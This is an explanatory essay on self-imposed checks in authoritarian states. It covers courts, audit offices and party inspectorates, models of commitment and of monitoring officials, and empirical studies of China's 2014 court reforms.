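# Independent courts, audit bodies and inspectorates inside authoritarian states

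## What courts, auditors and inspectors do in an authoritarian state

Like democracies, authoritarian states have courts, audit offices and inspectorates, and these bodies sometimes find against the governments that set them up. A judge may annul an official's order, or an auditor may report money missing from a ministry. Ginsburg and Moustafa, in the *Introduction* to their volume *Rule by Law* (2008), argued that rulers from Franco's Spain to Mubarak's Egypt left ordinary judges a good deal of autonomy. Political scientists had long assumed that judges under such governments were the ruler's pawns, and had written little about them. The argument leaves open whether judges, auditors and inspectors could ever stop the ruler or only helped him monitor lower officials. The answer also bears on the more speculative question of how an institution built by a singleton (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's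 term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level) could constrain it.

### The bodies and the states they serve

An authoritarian state is one where voters cannot remove the ruler through free and fair elections. The ruler is the person or small group that holds final power, such as the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party or the junta that governed Chile under Augusto Pinochet after the 1973 coup. Everyone below the ruler is a subordinate, including the governor of a province with tens of millions of people.

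*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's population living in the autocracies. It gives a range of 84 to 105 autocracies because some countries are close to the dividing line. It classes China as a closed autocracy, which holds no multiparty elections for the executive. It classes Egypt and Russia as electoral autocracies, which hold such elections but do not have enough freedom of speech and association, or fair enough elections, to count as democracies. Chile is now a democracy and the Soviet Union no longer exists, so the evidence from both is historical.

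A court decides disputes by applying law, and it normally cannot act until somebody brings a case. Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court, for example, could strike down statutes. A supreme audit institution, such as China's National Audit Office, is the national office that audits public money. Auditors can act without a complaint, but they mostly produce reports. A party inspectorate investigates and punishes members of the ruling party. In China, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection runs this work. The Soviet Union had party and state control commissions, which inspected and disciplined officials. Where nearly all senior officials are party members, a party inspectorate can investigate and punish people in almost any part of the government.

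A court, audit body or inspectorate is a self-imposed check if the ruler creates or tolerates it and it may find against his own government. An adverse finding is a judgment, audit result or disciplinary finding that goes against the party being examined.

### Checking subordinates and checking the ruler

Courts, auditors and inspectors can act as a check on subordinates by examining and punishing officials below the ruler. It is much harder for them to act as a check on the ruler, which requires that their adverse findings can stop or reverse what he himself wants. The two are easy to confuse because, from outside, both look like a government losing to its own judges.

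China's administrative courts let citizens challenge local officials but not the party's hold on power. Moustafa (2014), in *Law and Courts in Authoritarian Regimes*, draws on the legal scholar Randall Peerenboom's account of them. Starting in 1988, China established 1,400 specialised courts in which citizens could contest local officials' decisions as arbitrary, irregular or unduly slow. By Peerenboom's count, published in 2002, plaintiffs won 40 percent of their cases in whole or in part. The governing statute covered personal and property rights, so a farmer could win a case against the county over his land, but it excluded political rights such as speech and assembly.

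The ruler gains from these defeats because citizens' lawsuits give him information that his officials would have withheld. Officials know more about their own conduct than he does and have little reason to report it, and he has usually silenced the newspapers that might have reported it.

China's auditors likewise monitor bodies below the top leadership. The National People's Congress' *Audit Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) places the National Audit Office under the Premier, who heads the government but ranks below the party leader. The office audits ministries and lower governments and can demand their accounts. If auditors conclude that a rule from a higher organ is unlawful, they can only recommend that the organ revise it and, if it does not, refer the matter to whoever has authority over it. Presenting the latest amendment in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's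 *关于《中华人民共和国审计法（修正草案）》的说明* (2021), Auditor General Hou Kai said that the party had set up a Central Audit Commission to strengthen its centralised leadership over audit work.

Calling a court, audit body or inspectorate "independent" means little without specifying whom it is independent of. Cameron (2002), in *Judicial Independence*, defines a judge as independent relative to a particular actor, such as the executive or a wealthy litigant, and never in general. A Chinese judge, for example, might be wholly independent of the county chief while depending entirely on Beijing.

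### Four questions to ask of any such body

1. Who appoints its members, and who pays them?
2. Whom may it examine, and about what?
3. Who receives its findings?
4. What follows an adverse finding?

The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* sets out an ideal with which auditors in authoritarian states can be compared. INTOSAI, the international association of audit offices, endorsed it in 2007, and the current text dates from 2019.

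The easiest way to capture a checking body, meaning to bring it under the control of those it is supposed to check, is through appointments and pay. INTOSAI recommends that the head of an audit office be appointed in a way that keeps them independent of the executive, with a long fixed term and a budget the executive does not control. In China, a city's audit office works under both the mayor whose departments it audits and the audit office one level up, an arrangement called dual leadership. The law gives the chief auditor some protection. The city must consult the higher office before appointing or removing a chief auditor, and may not remove one who has obeyed the law, done the job and remained qualified for it.

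An institution's jurisdiction is separate from its independence, and rulers can limit one while allowing more of the other. Ginsburg and Moustafa recount that judges under the Argentine junta of 1976 to 1983 kept a fair amount of autonomy, but the regime carried out repression entirely outside the courts, with deadlier results. In Mexico under its long-ruling party, courts had wide formal authority but little autonomy. Even an ideal auditor's jurisdiction is limited. INTOSAI's text confines auditors to examining how a government carries out its policy, unless legislation specifically requires more. Without such legislation, they may report that a canal cost twice its budget, but not that digging it was a mistake.

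INTOSAI expects auditors to report to the legislature and to be free to publish. Under Chinese law, the audit report on the central budget goes to the Premier before anyone outside the government sees the findings. The government then presents its own yearly report on audit work to the legislature's standing committee. Auditors "may" announce results to the public, subject to rules on state secrets.

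Chinese auditors can enforce their findings by having the finance department suspend money tied to a violation, and governments must report to the standing committee on how they have corrected the problems the auditors found. A court has neither money nor troops and depends on other officials to carry out its judgments.

No audit office anywhere meets all of INTOSAI's conditions, according to INTOSAI's own declaration, so those in democracies fall short too. *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton 2012) compared 13 indicators used by researchers, some scoring formal rules such as tenure and others scoring how judges behave. The two kinds were at best weakly correlated, and in some cases negatively. Good answers on paper therefore settle little, and the four questions have to be asked about practice as well as statutes.

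### What rulers use courts for

Ginsburg and Moustafa listed five functions of courts under authoritarian rule. Moustafa later made it seven, mostly by splitting two of the originals:

- Controlling opponents. Singapore's government used press and public-order laws to wear down opposition parties and independent media.
- Disciplining officials, as in China's administrative courts.
- Holding the ruling group together. Chile's Constitutional Tribunal of 1981 gave the commanders of the armed services a place to settle their differences.
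- Attracting investment. Courts that can rule against the state help turn its promise not to seize property into a credible commitment, one that others believe because breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it.
- Containing elected bodies. Turkey's Constitutional Court banned dozens of political parties.
- Taking the blame for unpopular reforms. Egyptian judges dismantled socialist policies that the government wanted gone but did not care to attack openly.
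- Lending legitimacy. Ferdinand Marcos kept the Philippine Supreme Court open after declaring martial law in 1972.

Auditors and inspectors mainly serve the second of these purposes. One risk for the ruler is that several of these functions require the government to lose from time to time, because neither investors nor the public will trust a court that always sides with the state. He can limit that risk by losing cases he does not mind losing.

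### Why obedience proves so little

The share of court judgments a dictator obeys is a poor measure of whether courts constrain him. Suppose two dictators each lose 100 cases in their own courts in a year and obey every judgment. In the first country, every case concerns a local official who took bribes or overcharged for permits, and the dictator is glad to hear of it. In the second, 95 cases are like that, and the other five judgments forbid something the dictator had publicly set out to do. Only those five are evidence that a court can constrain a ruler. If the second dictator ignored them, his compliance rate would still be 95 percent, even though his courts had not stopped him from doing anything.

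Cameron describes power as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. If a judge and a ruler want the same outcome and get it, nobody can tell whose wish produced it. Researchers have to find cases where the two want different things and see who prevails. *What Is Judicial Independence?* similarly notes that when a court's decisions do not consistently favour any one group, powerful people may have been unable to impose their wishes, or may have chosen not to try.

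Litigants, judges and rulers all have reasons to avoid cases that would test a court's independence, so fewer of them reach a ruling. Litigants who expect to lose do not sue. Judges who expect reprisals avoid sensitive questions: Egypt's constitutional court issued dozens of liberal rulings but never ruled on the emergency laws or on the transfer of civilians to military courts. The ruler can also send sensitive cases to special tribunals. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton warn that a court that avoids conflict can look both autonomous and influential when it is neither. Moustafa adds that the more a court defers, the more institutional autonomy the regime tends to grant it, so a court may have autonomy because it poses no threat to the regime.

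Counting adverse rulings can also understate a court's strength. Rulers may not issue decrees they expect a court to strike down, so a strong court may rarely rule against them.

The informative cases are therefore those in which the ruler obeyed a ruling that hurt his interests. Evidence that it hurt them needs to come from before the judgment, such as a decree he had already issued or money he had already spent. Otherwise a ruling that helped him can be mistaken for a defeat, as with the Egyptian rulings against socialist policies. Chile is a strong candidate, though the regime there obeyed rules more than any single judgment. Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* examines that military regime, which left power according to rules it had set nine years earlier. Obedience of this sort need not come from respect for law to count as a check on the ruler. Verdugo, a legal scholar in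 Chile, argues that leaders may comply when they expect disobedience to harm them more, for instance by dividing their own side.

When a court rules against a ruler and he is blocked, the ruling may not be the cause. *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013), a review article by Thomas Pepinsky, discusses the possibility that authoritarian institutions only reflect deeper relations of power. If rival generals would have blocked the ruler anyway, the judgment made no difference to the outcome. To show that the court had an effect, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

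For local courts, researchers can sometimes make that comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose some counties hand the funding of their courts to the province while others keep it. Before the change, citizens suing the government win 20 percent of cases in the reforming counties and 22 percent in the rest. Two years later, the figures are 32 and 27 percent. The reforming counties gained 12 points and the others gained 5, so the estimated effect of the reform is 7 points. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the two groups and the effect of anything that moved both equally, such as a national campaign against corruption. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The assumption fails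 if, for example, the central government chose counties whose courts were already improving faster. The selection of cases also remains a problem, because a higher win rate may reflect a different mix of lawsuits rather than bolder judges.

Difference-in-differences needs many places, some with the reform and some without. Because a country has many counties, the method can give fairly firm estimates of how well a court checks local officials. There is only one ruler, so the evidence on how well a court checks him has to come from the few occasions when he lost something he wanted.

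## Why a ruler creates a body that can find against its government

A ruler who sets up a court or an inspectorate may later lose to it, so he needs a reason to take the risk. Two of the purposes listed earlier are such reasons. One is attracting investment, which calls for commitment and therefore a court that can stop the ruler himself. The other is disciplining officials, which calls for monitoring and therefore only a check on subordinates. Simple versions of both arguments, with invented numbers, show what each assumes.

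### A promise not to seize

Suppose foreign companies are deciding whether to build factories in a country. Once built, the factories cannot be moved. The ruler can tax them and receive T every year, or seize them and receive S once, then nothing afterwards because nobody will invest there again. He values money next year less than money today, by a discount factor d between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a payment of 10 next year is worth 9 to him now, and 10 the year after is worth 8.1.

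Taxing the factories indefinitely is therefore worth

T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

and he keeps his word only if this is at least S. With T = 10 and d = 0.9, keeping his word is worth 100. If S is 120, he seizes. The companies can work this out as well as he can, so they never build, and he gets neither the 100 nor the 120.

If a court makes seizure cost the ruler 20 or more, seizing brings in at most 100, which is no better than taxing. The companies can then believe his promise not to seize, and build. He ends up 100 better off because he has limited his own power to seize.

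The court has to add more if the ruler might lose power. With a 10 percent chance of losing it each year, he values next year's tax at 0.81 of this year's, so keeping his word is worth about 53 and the court must add 67. The court must also add more if it costs him money. If he loses 3 a year in lawsuits, keeping his word brings in 7 a year, worth 70 in all, and the court must add 50.

The standard example is Egypt's constitutional court, which Moustafa thinks the government created in 1979 to win back foreign investors. Some rulers have less need of such a court. Ginsburg and Moustafa point out that governments in resource-rich states such as Saudi Arabia and Myanmar can rely on a narrow source of revenue, and may judge that autonomous courts would do them more harm than good.

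### What stops the ruler from abolishing the court

A ruler who can create a court can also abolish it. Law & Liberty's *Judicial Independence, Authoritarian Politics, and Blame Shifting* calls a promise backed by such a court "little more than cheap talk". In the example, suppose the ruler would lose 20 by defying the court but only 5 by closing it. He closes it, seizes the factories and keeps 115, which is more than the 100 he would get from honest taxation. The companies foresee this too. The court protects them only if the ruler would also lose at least 20 by closing it, and something other than the court has to impose that loss.

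Much of this literature builds on North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which studies England after the revolution of 1688 rather than a dictatorship. It distinguishes between rules that a sovereign can readily revise and the same rules when he cannot. Using evidence from capital markets, it argues that the new institutions let the government commit itself to respecting property. But Parliament had just replaced one king and could threaten the next, so theorists who apply the argument to an authoritarian state have to find something else that can constrain the ruler.

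The court can restrain the ruler only if he would lose something by closing it that he would not lose by seizing the factories alone. The departure of investors is one possible loss, but as the argument stands, citing it counts the same loss twice. In the example, the ruler already gives up all future tax from the factories when he seizes them, and he seizes them anyway.

A court might protect a company's property even if the ruler can close the court, provided that closing it would frighten other investors. When a government seizes one company's factories and says that the company cheated on its taxes, other companies may not know whom to believe. They have much less doubt if a court rules the seizure unlawful and the ruler then closes the court. Suppose these other companies pay him 10 a year in total, and a quarter of that money leaves when he closes the court. He loses 2.5 a year, worth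 25 in all, which is enough to protect the factories if seizing them would gain him less than that. On this account, the court helps mainly by making a broken promise obvious to other companies, so the protection depends on how willing they are to leave.

That willingness varies with how profitable it is to stay. In *Informing the Autocrat*, a doctoral dissertation in political science, Dauzat (2020) tested what happens to courts when investment becomes more attractive for reasons outside the ruler's control. The data are 3,051 yearly observations of dictatorships in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East from 1957 to 2007. Dauzat measured how attractive each country was by changes in the world prices of its commodity exports. The measure leaves out any commodity of which the country produced more than a tenth of world output, because events at home might have moved the price.

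Judicial independence fell when prices rose. A price rise of one standard deviation lowered it by about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the same year, and by slightly less in each of the next two. The effect is small, but independence in these countries changes by only about 0.012 in an average year. Dauzat interprets this to mean that rulers who can attract investors anyway have less need to offer them independent judges. Export booms also fill the treasury, so the ruler may need investors less. On either interpretation, the threat of lost investment is weakest in good years, and a company that builds a factory has to operate through those years too.

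Reputation is another possible source of the cost. Law & Liberty allows that a ruler might put up with costly judgments to show that he takes a long view. Suppose investors cannot tell a patient ruler, with d = 0.95, from the impatient ruler above. The patient ruler values honest taxation at 200, so he would not seize the factories even if there were no court. The impatient ruler would accept losses of up to 120 to attract factories that he could then seize. The patient ruler can therefore prove himself only by accepting losses of more than 120, though less than the 200 the investment is worth to him, so losing a few cases over building permits would not be enough.

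Even a convincing signal of this kind does not restrain the ruler who sends it, because he already had no wish to seize. The signal can also become outdated. If the patient ruler comes to expect a 10 percent chance each year of losing power, honest taxation is worth only about 69 to him, and he seizes.

Some of the pressure on a ruler to leave a court alone can come from abroad. Ginsburg and Moustafa mention bilateral investment treaties that promise neutral settlement of disputes, and a ruler cannot close a foreign tribunal by decree. Pressure can also come from inside the regime, if rivals who share power with the ruler would resist an attack on the court, or if he wants independent judges to protect him should he lose office. All of these pressures depend on somebody other than the court being able to hurt him.

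### Catching officials, and paying the people who catch them

Monitoring looks easier, because the ruler wants the court or inspectorate to succeed. Take a customs chief who gains b by stealing. With probability p the ruler finds out and imposes a penalty F. Stealing is worth b − pF to the customs chief, so he stays honest if

p ≥ b/F.

With b = 10 and F = 50, the ruler has to catch one theft in five. If he raises the penalty to 100, he only has to catch one in ten. This seems to favour harsh penalties and few inspectors, because inspections cost more than threats.

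Inspectors also have interests of their own. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in a journal the next year, Tirole analysed organisations in which a supervisor stands between the person at the top and the person doing the work. He argued that coalitions in these organisations can greatly reduce how much effort goes into supervision and how much information passes between levels.

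In the customs example, an inspector who has found proof of the theft can sell his silence. The customs chief would pay up to 50 for it, because a report would cost him that much. If the ruler pays the inspector 20 for a report, both men gain from any bribe between 20 and 50. A customs chief who bargains well might pay barely more than 20. His expected cost of stealing is then about 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than his gain of 10, so he steals.

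To prevent the deal, the ruler must reward honest reporting with at least 50, the largest possible bribe. Harsh penalties are therefore more expensive than they seemed, because doubling F to 100 doubles what the customs chief will pay for silence, and the reward must double too. The ruler can offer less if bribes are hard to hide or if he punishes inspectors who take them. But large rewards also give inspectors a reason to invent thefts. The example avoids this problem by assuming that inspectors can conceal evidence but not forge it.

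The customs chief may also pay the inspector not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of bribe to Tirole's model. Suppose an inspection takes effort that the inspector values at 4 and has a one-in-five chance of proving a theft, which earns him a reward of 50. Inspecting a thief is worth 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6 to him. The thief gains 10, so he can offer the inspector 8, payable at the end of the year, and still profit. If inspections proved theft half the time, inspecting would be worth 21, more than the thief could match. Bac and Kucuksenel similarly conclude that the person at the top can ignore these bribes when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort.

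A second inspector raises the total bribe needed to prevent a report. Suppose both inspectors see the same proof, and the ruler pays a single reward to whichever of them reports first. Each could collect the whole reward if the other kept quiet, so the customs chief has to pay each of them at least that much. With a reward of 25, he would need 50 in bribes, which is no better for him than the penalty, so the ruler needs to offer only half the reward he would need with one inspector. This works only while the inspectors are rivals. If they agree to act together, they can gain 25 from reporting and up to 50 from silence, so they will take the bribes. The ruler therefore has reason to keep them in separate offices, under separate superiors. He could appoint a third person to watch for collusion, but that person can take bribes too, so eventually the ruler has to do the watching himself.

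The model cannot cover the ruler's own misconduct. He sets the penalties, so F is zero for anything he does himself, and no rate of detection will deter him. He also pays the rewards and receives the reports, so an inspector with proof against him can take it only to him. Extending the model to the ruler would require another party who could punish him and pay the inspectors, and the commitment model also lacked such a party.

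### Patrols and complaints

The ruler still has to detect enough thefts, and inspecting everyone is expensive. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the United States Congress can supervise government agencies. Congress can use "police patrols", which routinely examine agencies by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, or "fire alarms", rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists access to information and the right to challenge agency decisions in court as examples of fire alarms.

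McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer to rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from citizens and interest groups, rather than inspect agencies themselves. Other people then do most of the monitoring, and legislators can concentrate on the problems their voters care about and take credit for solving them. A Congress that seems to neglect its agencies may therefore be supervising them quite well.

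An authoritarian ruler does not need credit from voters in the same way, but he saves money when citizens bring cases against dishonest officials. If he has 1,000 customs officers and needs to catch one theft in five, he must inspect about 200 of them a year, even if every inspection of a thief succeeds. If a quarter of the merchants whom officers cheat go to court and prove it, he reaches the same level without sending any inspectors. Mexico's ruling party, which held power from 1929 to 2000, had a procedure of this kind, the *amparo* suit, in which citizens could challenge officials for violating their constitutional rights. Ginsburg and Moustafa, drawing on the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni, note that citizens could use it to challenge a bureaucrat's arbitrary application of a policy without threatening the policy itself. Dauzat reports that courts heard more than 63,000 *amparo*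 cases against the government in 1974.

Complaints depend on victims knowing they have been wronged. A merchant notices when a customs officer overcharges him, but no particular person notices when the officer steals from the customs budget, and a merchant who bribes him to undercount a cargo benefits from the fraud. Detecting these thefts takes auditors or inspectors. Complaints ("alarms") can also draw attention away from routine inspections ("patrols"). Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) observes that alarms grab headlines and that Congress has tended to avoid patrols. In an authoritarian state, the person complaining may also have to go on living under the official he has accused.

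A dictator must also decide whether to believe a complaint. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described a debate in which some scholars assumed that expert officials would always mislead legislators and others assumed that oversight would be enough. A dictator has a similar difficulty with complainants, because a company gains from the removal of any charge it pays, including charges he is content for his officials to collect.

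### Why a ruler may prefer a loyal court

In Dauzat's theory, rulers often reward loyal officials by letting them enrich themselves through corruption, which is cheaper than paying them openly and easier to hide. But corruption drives investors away, so the ruler wants to allow some of it and stop the rest. He cannot tell how much there is, because officials understate it and companies exaggerate it.

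In Dauzat's model, corruption takes some share of a company's profits, and every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The ruler tolerates corruption up to a certain level, say 60 percent, and wants anything worse removed. The company wants all corruption removed. The ruler can investigate a complaint himself, but at a cost that varies from case to case.

Without a court, the company complains about corruption whatever its level. The ruler knows that corruption exceeds his limit in only 40 percent of cases, so he does nothing unless he can investigate cheaply. The company could not earn his trust by complaining only about serious cases, because if he began to act on its complaints alone, it would go back to complaining about every case.

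A judge can solve this problem because she has no stake in the case. She has her own limit for corruption and declares anything above it illegal. Dauzat treats her independence as the distance between her limit and the ruler's. The table shows how likely a ruler with a limit of 60 percent is to agree when different judges rule "illegal".

| Judge's limit | Chance that the ruler agrees | What he does if he does not investigate |
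|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | Enforces the ruling |
| 40% | 67% | Enforces the ruling |
| 20% | 50% | Enforces the ruling, though only just |
| 10% | 44% | Ignores the ruling |

If the judge's limit is 40 percent, for example, the ruler can infer from a ruling of "illegal" that corruption is between 40 and 100 percent. Two thirds of that range is above his own limit, so he does better to enforce the ruling than to ignore it. A judge with a limit of 10 percent sides with companies so often that the ruler stops trusting her, which leaves companies worse off than they would be with a more loyal judge. Companies therefore gain from judicial independence only up to a point. The ruler appoints the most loyal judge he can without deterring companies from investing.

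The court in this model sometimes stops things the ruler wanted, but he never obeys a judgment that he knows is against his interests. With the 40 percent judge, he investigates about a third of the rulings of "illegal", the ones he can check easily. When he finds that the corruption was within his limit, he overrides her. He enforces the other two thirds without investigating, and some of those rulings remove corruption that was also within his limit.

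This would explain why courts full of loyal judges rule against the government so often. In Mexico, presidents chose Supreme Court justices for their loyalty to the party, and nearly half of the justices served for less than six years. The court nevertheless struck down 51.57 percent of the expropriation orders in the 510 challenges it decided during the party's rule. About 64 percent of the challenges concerned orders from state or municipal governments, which fits the idea that presidents used judges to watch lower officials. The rest concerned federal orders, where it is harder to assume that the president welcomed a ruling against the government.

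Dauzat's Argentine example is harder still. In 1980 the Supreme Court, all of whose members had been appointed by the military junta, ordered the government to pay the owners of expropriated sugar mills more than 23 billion pesos to compensate for the falling value of the currency. Dauzat found no sign that the government refused to pay or punished the judges. Under the theory, the junta would have paid because it wanted to limit what officials took from investors. Nothing in Dauzat's account of the case shows that the junta's leaders wanted this before the court ruled.

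The export-price test gives the theory some support. When prices rose and courts became less independent, governments purged judges less often and complied with rulings slightly more. The model predicts this if rulers have less reason to second-guess loyal judges. However, the compliance estimates are imprecise, and purges only indirectly measure how often a ruler reviews judgments.

Expert ratings of compliance fit the theory less well. Dauzat uses a survey in which country experts rate how often a government complies with important high-court decisions "with which it disagrees". For dictatorships between 1946 and 2008, the average rating was 1.8 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), which Dauzat interprets as roughly half the time. A ruler who obeys only when he agrees, or when he has not checked, should score close to zero. The experts may have counted cases in which a ministry disagreed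 but the ruler did not. Otherwise, some dictators have knowingly obeyed judgments they disliked, which monitoring cannot explain.

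## Who appoints and pays the judges: China's court reforms as a test

In Dauzat's model, the ruler picks the judge who will watch his officials, but in China before 2014, local officials chose their own judges. A county's leaders set the county court's budget and decided which judges to promote, and that court heard lawsuits against the county and its favourite companies. Two reforms that began in 2014 changed this. One moved control of the courts' money and staff from the county to the province. The other did not change who employed the judges, but sent lawsuits against a county government to a court in another county. Both reforms were introduced in different places at different times, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate their effects.

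### How a county controlled its court

China has about 3,000 county-level courts, where 97 percent of civil lawsuits begin. *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how counties controlled these courts before the reforms. The county government approved the court's budget, including judges' salaries and bonuses. The local people's congress had the final say on promotions and on who became court president. Higher courts heard appeals and advised on the law but did not decide judges' pay or careers.

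County leaders had good reason to use this power. Local companies paid local taxes, and officials competed for promotion partly on economic growth. An outside company suing a local one normally had to do so in the local company's home court.

*Making Local Courts Work* (Lei and Li, 2022) draws on lawsuits involving listed companies. Courts fully supported local litigants' claims in 46.8 percent of cases, but outsiders' claims in only 28 percent. Between 2018 and 2020, the technology company Tencent won 94.3 percent of its cases in its home district's court and 53.57 percent in Beijing.

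Such gaps do not prove bias, because companies may bring stronger cases at home. Judges' careers are better evidence. Liu and colleagues found that before the reform, judges who ruled more often for local companies against outsiders were promoted more often, and courts that did so received more money. Both patterns disappeared once the province took over.

### Moving control to the province

The Communist Party's Central Committee announced the provincial takeover in November 2013. Lei and Li point out that the plan was odd because it freed courts from the county by making them depend on a higher government. In 1987 Zhao Ziyang, then the party's general secretary, had drafted a proposal that went further and would have abolished the central party committee that oversees courts and police. Other senior leaders vetoed it because they feared losing control of the courts.

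Provincial officials can favour companies too, but Lei and Li expected them to do it less. A factory that pays a large share of a county's taxes pays a much smaller share of the province's, and it would have to leave the province to carry out a threat to move. Liu and colleagues suggest that stopping at the province was practical because Beijing can supervise 31 provincial governments far more easily than over 2,800 counties.

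The reform began with 152 courts in 2014 and covered more than 70 percent of China's local courts by the end of 2021. Liu and colleagues downloaded 133 million judgments from the Supreme People's Court's public website and selected about 1.17 million in which an outside company had sued a local one. The loser normally pays the court fees, so the researchers measured the defendant's win rate by the share the plaintiff paid. A defendant who had to pay a quarter of the fees counted as having won 75 percent.

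Local defendants' win rate averaged 45 percent, and provincial control lowered it by 3.3 percentage points, or 7.3 percent. When both companies were local, the win rate hardly changed, so judges had not become harsher on defendants in general. Liu and colleagues also found no sign that win rates were falling in the affected courts before the reform.

The size of the fall depended on the defendant's political ties. Liu and colleagues counted a company as tied to a government if it had won a procurement contract from it. For companies tied to a county or a prefecture (the tier between county and province), the win rate fell by 7.6 points, or 15.8 percent. For companies tied to the provincial or central government, it fell by 1 point, with a margin of error of almost 6 points in either direction. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a modest fall remains possible. But state-owned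 companies showed the same pattern. Those owned by local governments did worse after the reform, while those owned by the provincial or central government did not.

Plaintiffs from other provinces also gained less. Local defendants' win rate fell by 5.3 points against companies from elsewhere in the province, but by only 1.8 points against companies from outside it. The reform had less effect where the local leader had once worked in the provincial government. Provincial control therefore weakened county favouritism but did not remove the province's own. The China Story's *Judicial (In)dependence Under Xi* similarly concludes that, under the wider reforms, courts gained a little standing against local governments while the party tightened its control over the courts.

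### The same judge, before and after

The fall of 3.3 points probably understates how much judges' behavior changed, because the reform also made small outside companies more willing to sue large local ones, and such plaintiffs tend to win less often.

To compare similar cases, Liu and colleagues examined lawsuits that companies had filed in the six months before a court's reform, some of which ended before the reform and some after it. Rulings by the same judge were 9.5 points less favourable to local defendants after the reform, almost three times the overall estimate.

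The companies in the earlier and later cases had similar characteristics, but disputes still unresolved when the reform took effect may have been harder than those the judges had already settled. New judges cannot explain the result, because the same judges handled both sets of cases under different employers.

Liu and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that judges freed from county control had begun selling verdicts to both sides. Judges approved outside plaintiffs' requests to examine evidence or call experts 24.7 percent more often, and outside plaintiffs appealed 15.4 percent less. One apparent drawback was that provinces knew less about individual judges than counties had, and were slightly more likely to promote the less able ones.

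Outside investment in the reformed counties rose by 11.2 percent. This bears on the argument that rulers need independent courts to attract investors, because the reform protected investors only from local officials and did nothing to stop the central leadership from seizing a factory. But the extra money came mainly from other counties in the same prefecture, with no significant increase from further away.

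Liu and colleagues estimate that extending the reform to the whole country could add up to 1.9 percent to China's GDP. They multiply the rise of about 11 percent in the number of outside investments by the 17.1 percent share of companies that come from outside the county where they operate, which assumes that these companies' entire output would grow in the same proportion. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Judicial Independence and Corporate Total Factor Productivity* that listed companies became more productive after provinces took over the courts.

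### Moving the lawsuit instead

Until the second reform, a farmer who thought the county had paid too little for his land had to sue in that county's court. In *Suing the government under weak rule of law*, Cao, Liu and Zhou (2023) studied what happened when such cases moved to a court in another county in the same prefecture. The prefecture's court assigned cases against each county to a court in advance, so officials could not pick a friendly court for a particular lawsuit.

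Cao and colleagues analysed 62,392 judgments from 2,000 counties between 2013 and 2018. Governments lost 41 percent of these cases overall. Moving a case to another county made the government 3.9 percentage points more likely to lose. The effect took about eight months to appear and was still there three years later.

Some prefectures sent every case to a single court, so that court still heard lawsuits against its own county. These counties had adopted the rest of the 2014 changes to the law on suing officials. If moving cases was what made governments more likely to lose, these county governments should have been no more likely to lose than before, and Cao and colleagues found no significant change. Only about 2 percent of the judgments came from these counties, so the estimate is imprecise, but it points towards fewer government defeats.

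The reform most clearly affected some of the most powerful departments. Police became 10.4 percentage points more likely to lose, and land and housing offices 5.3 points. Individual citizens became 4.7 points more likely to win, while companies, which usually have better lawyers, gained little.

When the county government itself was the defendant, its chance of losing rose by only 0.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Cao and colleagues suggest that county leaders rank high enough to influence a court in a neighbouring county, but township leaders do not. The two counties also answer to the same prefecture. Cao and colleagues recommend moving cases across prefecture boundaries as well.

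People also filed about 11 percent more lawsuits after the reform, and trials took longer. But audits found no significant change in how much public money county governments misused. Misuse of public money, like theft from the customs budget, has no particular victim who would sue.

Citizens' ratings of their county governments fell slightly. Cao and colleagues think the new lawsuits exposed misconduct people had not known about. A ruler who hopes such courts will make his government more popular may be disappointed, at least at first.

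### Why other studies found so little

In *Conditional Justice*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied a random sample of 3,993 judgments from more than 70,000 lawsuits against the government and found that centralising the management of local courts did not improve plaintiffs' chances of winning. A plaintiff's odds were 84 percent lower when the defendant was the police, which would reduce an even chance of winning to about 14 percent. The odds also fell by 43 percent for each level the defendant ranked above the court.

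Zhou and colleagues' finding seems to contradict that of Liu and colleagues because the two studies examined different kinds of lawsuits. Zhou and colleagues looked at lawsuits against the government, while Liu and colleagues looked at disputes between companies, in which the county might want to help one side but was not itself being sued.

Cao and colleagues tested both reforms on lawsuits against the government. Provincial control of courts raised the government's chance of losing by about 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. This agrees with the result of Zhou and colleagues. Moving the case to another county, however, had a clear effect.

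A judge whose promotion depends on the province might well stop favouring local companies but still hesitate to rule against the county government. The county government cares more about cases where it is the defendant, and is more likely to use its remaining influence in them. That would explain the pattern, although none of these studies tests it directly.

The sample may also be too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose the 3,993 judgments were split evenly between reformed and unreformed courts, and between the periods before and after the change, and plaintiffs won about 40 percent. Chance alone would then typically shift the estimated effect by about 3 points, so a real gain of 3.9 points would usually go undetected.

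Drawing on interviews with judges, Yueduan Wang (2020) found in *"Detaching" Courts from Local Politics?* that local governments kept considerable power over appointments and budgets after these had formally passed to the province. Meng Ye (2023), in *The Limits of Judicial Reforms*, went further and concluded that centralisation had largely failed. That study drew on interviews with some 50 judges, prosecutors and party officials between 2017 and 2019, mainly in four places in south-eastern China.

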